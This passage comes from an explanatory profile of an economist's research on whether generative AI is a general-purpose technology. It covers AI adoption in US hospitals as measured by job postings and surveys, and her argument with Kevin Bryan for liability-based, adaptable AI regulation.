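This criterion is the easiest to confirm, and there is now evidence for it besides counts of researchers. Baily and colleagues report that the cost of training a comparable model halved about every eight months through 2024, and that the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24% a year from 2007 to 2024. Over the same period, generative AI matched human performance on one test after another.

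#### Innovation in application sectors

The evidence here is more mixed. The OECD's 2025 report *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* concludes that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria. According to PPC Land's summary, *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, the report counts 5,994 generative AI patents in the life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance between 2000 and 2023, compared with 32,780 in software. Most of the inventing was therefore still close to the industry that produces the technology.

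Baily and colleagues also see signs of follow-on innovation, but many of their examples, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, come from technology companies. A hospital or bank that redesigns its services around AI would be stronger evidence. Baily and colleagues also cite Bresnahan's 2024 observation that companies had adopted earlier kinds of AI mainly where they needed little innovation of their own, for example because they had been digital from the start. This is the most serious doubt about the paper's conclusion, because research jobs can spread across industries before those industries have changed how they work.

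The Census survey is consistent with Bresnahan's concern. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that workers used it mainly for writing, document analysis and finding information. New companies may be changing more than old ones. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which the number of new firms rose by 10% to 20% in industries where AI is most useful to founders, although new firms are not necessarily innovative.

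### Why the paper is not a growth forecast

Even a technology that clearly met all three criteria could raise productivity by a little or a lot, soon or decades later. Goldfarb and colleagues rank technologies but don't forecast how large any gain will be or when it will come. Goldfarb said in 2023 that he had no idea whether the big productivity boost would come in a week, a year or ten years. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) estimate how much AI could add to productivity growth, but they assume that it is a general-purpose technology, so their estimate isn't evidence that it is one.

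In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The theory of general-purpose technologies predicts a slow start, so this doesn't count against machine learning being one, but a technology that never delivered large gains would look the same at this stage.

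## What has she argued about AI in hospitals and about regulating AI?

If the gains from a general-purpose technology come late because each industry has to work out its own uses, hospitals are a good place to observe that process. Much hospital work involves prediction, the task machine learning performs, from diagnosing patients to estimating how many nurses a ward will need. Teodoridis and Avi Goldfarb have studied hospitals' use of AI since before ChatGPT, and for most of that time hospitals used little of it.

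### Hiring from 2015 to 2018

In *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2020) linked 1.84 million job postings to 4,556 US hospitals. They found that only 1,479 postings, from 126 hospitals (2.8%), listed skills in artificial intelligence, machine learning or natural language processing. They described this low adoption as a puzzle, given the heavy press coverage of medical AI.

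*Machine Learning in Healthcare?*, the preliminary version, reported that about 1 in 1,250 hospital jobs required AI skills, compared with 1 in 174 jobs in finance and insurance and 1 in 72 in the information industry. Health care and social assistance, taken together, had the second-lowest share of such jobs among 20 industries.

Clinical jobs made up 60% of all hospital postings but only 7% of the AI postings (105), while 965 of the AI postings were administrative. Hospitals had long used information technology for billing, although popular writing at the time was mostly about clinical uses of AI.

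Larger hospitals and those in larger counties were more likely to post AI jobs, as with earlier information technology. Hospitals that pay their doctors a salary instead of a fee for each service were also more likely to post them. In a logit model, the odds that a posting asked for AI skills were about 2.3 times as high at these hospitals (exp(0.840) ≈ 2.3).

Teodoridis and her coauthors suggested that this might reflect incentives. People who decide on hiring may avoid a technology that could replace them, and salaried doctors may have less to lose. In support, they found almost no difference between hospitals with salaried doctors and other hospitals in research postings, where AI is more likely to help the person hiring than to replace them. Teaching hospitals, which people often regard as better, were no more likely to hire for AI, so quality alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

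The authors call this evidence suggestive, and it is weak. Hospitals that pay salaries also differ from other hospitals in how professionally they are managed and who makes decisions. Very few AI postings were clinical, so the result rests mainly on administrative jobs, although the salary model concerns how hospitals pay doctors.

### Four obstacles

In a 2022 Brookings essay, *Why is AI Adoption in Healthcare Lagging?*, Goldfarb and Teodoridis identified four likely causes: the limits of algorithms, access to data, regulation and misaligned incentives. Doctors may distrust a prediction that nobody can explain. Patients' records are scattered across providers, making it hard to assemble the large datasets that machine learning needs. Privacy law restricts the pooling of records, new medical technologies need approval, and hospitals may fear lawsuits over an algorithm's mistakes. Finally,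 AI may threaten the people who decide whether to adopt it.

Some remedies for one obstacle make another worse. A clinical trial can show that an algorithm works even if how it works is unclear, but trials lengthen approval. Common record formats would help developers combine data from many hospitals, at some risk to privacy. Clear liability rules would let hospitals estimate what an error might cost, but rules that put the whole cost on hospitals could further discourage them from adopting AI. Changing how hospitals pay doctors would help only if the incentive explanation is right, and it has the least evidence behind it.

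### Three ways to count an adopter

Hospitals' use of AI had changed by 2022, but the size of the change depends on what counts as adoption. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025) compared three measures of adoption in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*. Xianda (Henry) He was Teodoridis's doctoral student.

| Measure | Adopters | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
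| American Hospital Association survey | 27% | AI in hospital operations | Clinical uses, such as reading scans |
| Revelio Labs employment data | 14% | Staff with AI skills | AI bought from a supplier |
| Dimensions publication data | 8% | AI research by people affiliated with the hospital | Hospitals that use AI but publish nothing about it |

The gaps partly reflect what each source counts, as they do in the surveys and job postings for other industries. A small hospital that buys scheduling software may count as an adopter only in the survey, and a university hospital may publish papers on an algorithm that no ward uses.

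Even the survey figure depends on how researchers count. In *How Are US Hospitals Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Bin Abdul Baten analyzed the association's 2022 data on five uses of AI: predicting patient demand, optimizing workflow, automating routine tasks, scheduling staff and predicting staffing needs. He counted 1,107 adopters, or 18.7%, which implies a total of about 5,900 hospitals. That number of adopters would be 27% of 4,100 hospitals, so the gap between the two studies could come simply from how each treats hospitals that didn't answer.

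Goldfarb and colleagues found more AI adoption in larger hospitals and in metropolitan areas, the same pattern as for business use of the internet and for electronic medical records. When companies were adopting the internet, being in a city partly made up for being small, perhaps because a small company could find technical help nearby. A small hospital in a big city doesn't seem to get that advantage with AI.

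Later surveys show similar gaps. The St. Louis Fed's *The Use of AI in the Health Care Workplace* reports 2023 adoption rates of 43.9% for hospitals in metropolitan areas, 28.1% for those in areas next to them and 17.7% for those farther away. The gap is even wider between hospitals that belong to a multi-hospital system and independent ones. According to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy, 86% of system hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. A system can choose and test a product once for all its hospitals.

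### Have hospitals finally started to use AI?

In *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the Healthcare Industry*, a February 2025 essay for Competition Policy International, Goldfarb and Teodoridis contrast the 2.8% adoption rate of 2015–2018 with the 27% of hospitals that reported administrative uses by 2022. These figures differ almost tenfold but aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from job postings and the second from a survey about use. A closer comparison is between the 2.8% and the 14% of hospitals that had staff with AI skills, a fivefold rise. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a hospital can have skilled staff without having advertised for them.

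Newer figures support the essay's conclusion. ASTP found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It asked about AI built into electronic health records, which hospitals most often use to predict how ill an inpatient will become, so its figures are much higher than those for operational uses. Billing and scheduling were the fastest-growing uses. TechTarget reported on a survey of 2,174 hospitals, which found that 31.5% were using generative AI within their records systems in 2024.

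Doctors have taken up AI even faster. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026, 81% used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023 (cited in Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). This doesn't measure hospital adoption, because a doctor can use a chatbot that the hospital never bought.

TechTarget reports that about 8.3% of firms in health care as a whole used AI in 2025, still below the 11.6% in finance and insurance and the 23.2% in information services. The gap with finance has probably narrowed, since finance jobs were seven times as likely as hospital jobs to require AI skills in 2015–2018, but the earlier comparison measures hiring and the later one measures use.

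The 2020 study had too few adopters to show whether AI benefits patients or budgets. *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (2026) cites an estimate that wide use of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health care spending, but the estimate comes from case studies and spending data, not randomized trials.

### Why innovation is under-rewarded

Regulation is only one of the obstacles in the hospital essay, but Teodoridis made it her main subject in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024), written with Kevin Bryan, who teaches strategy at the University of Toronto. They reject two assumptions that they see behind much of the debate: that rules, more than markets, determine how a technology develops, and that governments should regulate AI like a finished product.

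They start from the premise that inventors usually receive only part of the value of what they invent. The first company pays for the research, and others can copy the result or build on it for less. Strong liability can therefore reduce useful research. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to society, of which the company captures $12 million. The company makes $2 million and goes ahead. If the project also has an expected harm of $5 million and the law makes the company pay for all of it, the company would lose $3 million, so it drops a project that would have left society $15 million better off.

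With no liability, the same company would go ahead even if the expected harm were $25 million, which would leave society $5 million worse off. Bryan and Teodoridis also recognize that when companies gain from being first but don't bear the cost of accidents, they race to market whatever the risk. A regulator therefore has to encourage research in general, discourage harmful projects, and keep companies from all following one fashionable approach.

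Markets can push AI in harmful directions even without a race. Bryan and Teodoridis describe the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that companies will automate too many jobs, because they don't count wages as a benefit, and will give too little attention to harms to democracy. Bryan and Teodoridis don't think universities can solve this alone, since academics also follow incentives, such as publishing in journals and winning grants, and specialize more narrowly as knowledge grows. They prefer collaboration between companies and universities, which they say has kept several technical approaches in development in quantum computing, for example.

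### Why rules for a new technology go wrong

Regulators also know too little. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first proposal for an AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models or the word "generative". Early American laws addressed narrower problems, such as undisclosed bots and AI that screens job applicants. Within three years, policymakers worried most about a kind of AI that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote any of these laws.

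A rule can also block the solution to the problem it addresses. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of a limit on model size, which could backfire if larger models are easier to interpret and to align with users' intentions. They cite growing evidence that this is so, but a larger model may follow instructions better while the reasons for its behavior become harder to understand. A size limit would then have a safety benefit as well as a drawback.

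Their main historical case is nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of reactor types. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission began accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favor the same designs. Light water reactors took over worldwide, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for either safety or efficiency. The case shows that early rules can entrench a design, but the rules weren't the only cause, because the US Navy had already given light water reactors a head start by choosing them for its submarines.

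### What Bryan and Teodoridis recommend

They make four recommendations:

- Governments should encourage companies and universities to work together, especially on safety and other work that is hard to profit from.
- Regulators should name the exact market failure they want to correct and explain why market incentives make it worse.
- Lawmakers should generally prefer liability after harm occurs to bans beforehand, and restrict development in advance only when a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.
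- Rules should be easy to change, perhaps with the help of standing expert bodies.

Bryan and Teodoridis treat safety as a real problem that markets may partly solve. A company that wants to sell a better coding assistant has to make its model more controllable, even if it doesn't care about safety. This incentive works for failures that customers notice, but it gives companies much less reason to fix failures that are rare or hidden, or that harm someone other than the customer.

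More competition is not a reliable fix either. Bryan and Teodoridis cite work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on companies that can sell either a safer product or a slightly better but more harmful one. Strong competition makes the safer product harder to sell, but it also lowers profits, so a company gives up less by choosing the safer product. It isn't clear in advance which effect is larger, so Bryan and Teodoridis favor rules that set goals over rules that prescribe methods.

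### The case for caution

Liability works poorly for disasters. A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it weigh the full harm it could cause. Compensation also doesn't undo permanent damage.

Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modeled how to regulate technologies with this kind of risk. As Bryan and Teodoridis describe the result, a planner may want to keep AI out of high-risk industries until its use in safer ones has shown that the harms are unlikely. The result applies when harms are irreversible and correlated across industries and the government can't tax each industry differently.

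A simplified two-year example, which is not their model, shows why waiting can be better. In it, b is the yearly benefit of using AI in a risky industry, p is the chance that AI is dangerous there, and H is the harm if it is. After one year everyone learns whether it is dangerous, from safer industries if the risky one has waited, and the risky industry uses AI in the second year only if it is safe.

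- Value of starting now = b − pH + (1 − p)b
- Value of waiting = (1 − p)b

Starting now is better only if the yearly benefit, b, is greater than the chance of danger, p, times the cost of the harm, H. Suppose the yearly benefit is $10 million and the chance of danger is 10%. If people can repair the harm for $20 million, its expected cost is $2 million, so the industry should start. If the harm is permanent and valued at $200 million, its expected cost is $20 million, so the industry should wait.

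The example also shows where the two sides disagree. Caution makes sense if harm is hard to reverse and society can learn about it elsewhere in the meantime. If only use in the risky industry reveals the danger, society learns nothing by waiting a year. Bryan and Teodoridis put more weight on this need to experiment, and on the chance that a regulator will restrict the wrong thing. Restricting AI by industry also assumes that the harm stays in the industry where people use AI, but keeping AI out of nuclear plants wouldn't prevent someone from using a model to help attack one.

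Bryan and Teodoridis present the Acemoglu–Lensman approach as a possible strategy and use the example of nuclear plants themselves. So they differ from advocates of caution mainly on how to handle harms that are severe but vague, because they support advance restrictions only when a harm is specific and foreseeable. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock agree that regulating AI well will be unusually difficult, but they argue that delay also has risks.

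Events since 2024 have tested only part of the essay. The EU's final AI Act covers the general-purpose models that the 2021 proposal missed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that providers of the most advanced of these models must report serious incidents, although the scope of that duty is legally uncertain. This supports the view that early drafts miss important risks, but it also shows that lawmakers can correct those drafts. It doesn't settle whether strict rules reduce investment.

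### Her public record on AI safety

Teodoridis's most direct published comments on AI safety are in her essay with Bryan. She and Bryan briefly mention alignment as an example of a problem that regulation might make harder to solve, and accept that AI could "impose substantial costs on humanity". They don't estimate the probability of a catastrophe or forecast when AI might surpass people.

Teodoridis's April 2025 CV lists no publication devoted to alignment or catastrophic risk. Its list of presentations includes a 2024 conference in Monterey, California, called "The Economics of Transformative AI", but not the title of her talk. She has also been an affiliate of USC's Neely Center for Ethical Leadership and Decision Making since 2023. Neither entry shows what she thinks about these risks, and the lack of publications on them is not evidence that she considers them unimportant.
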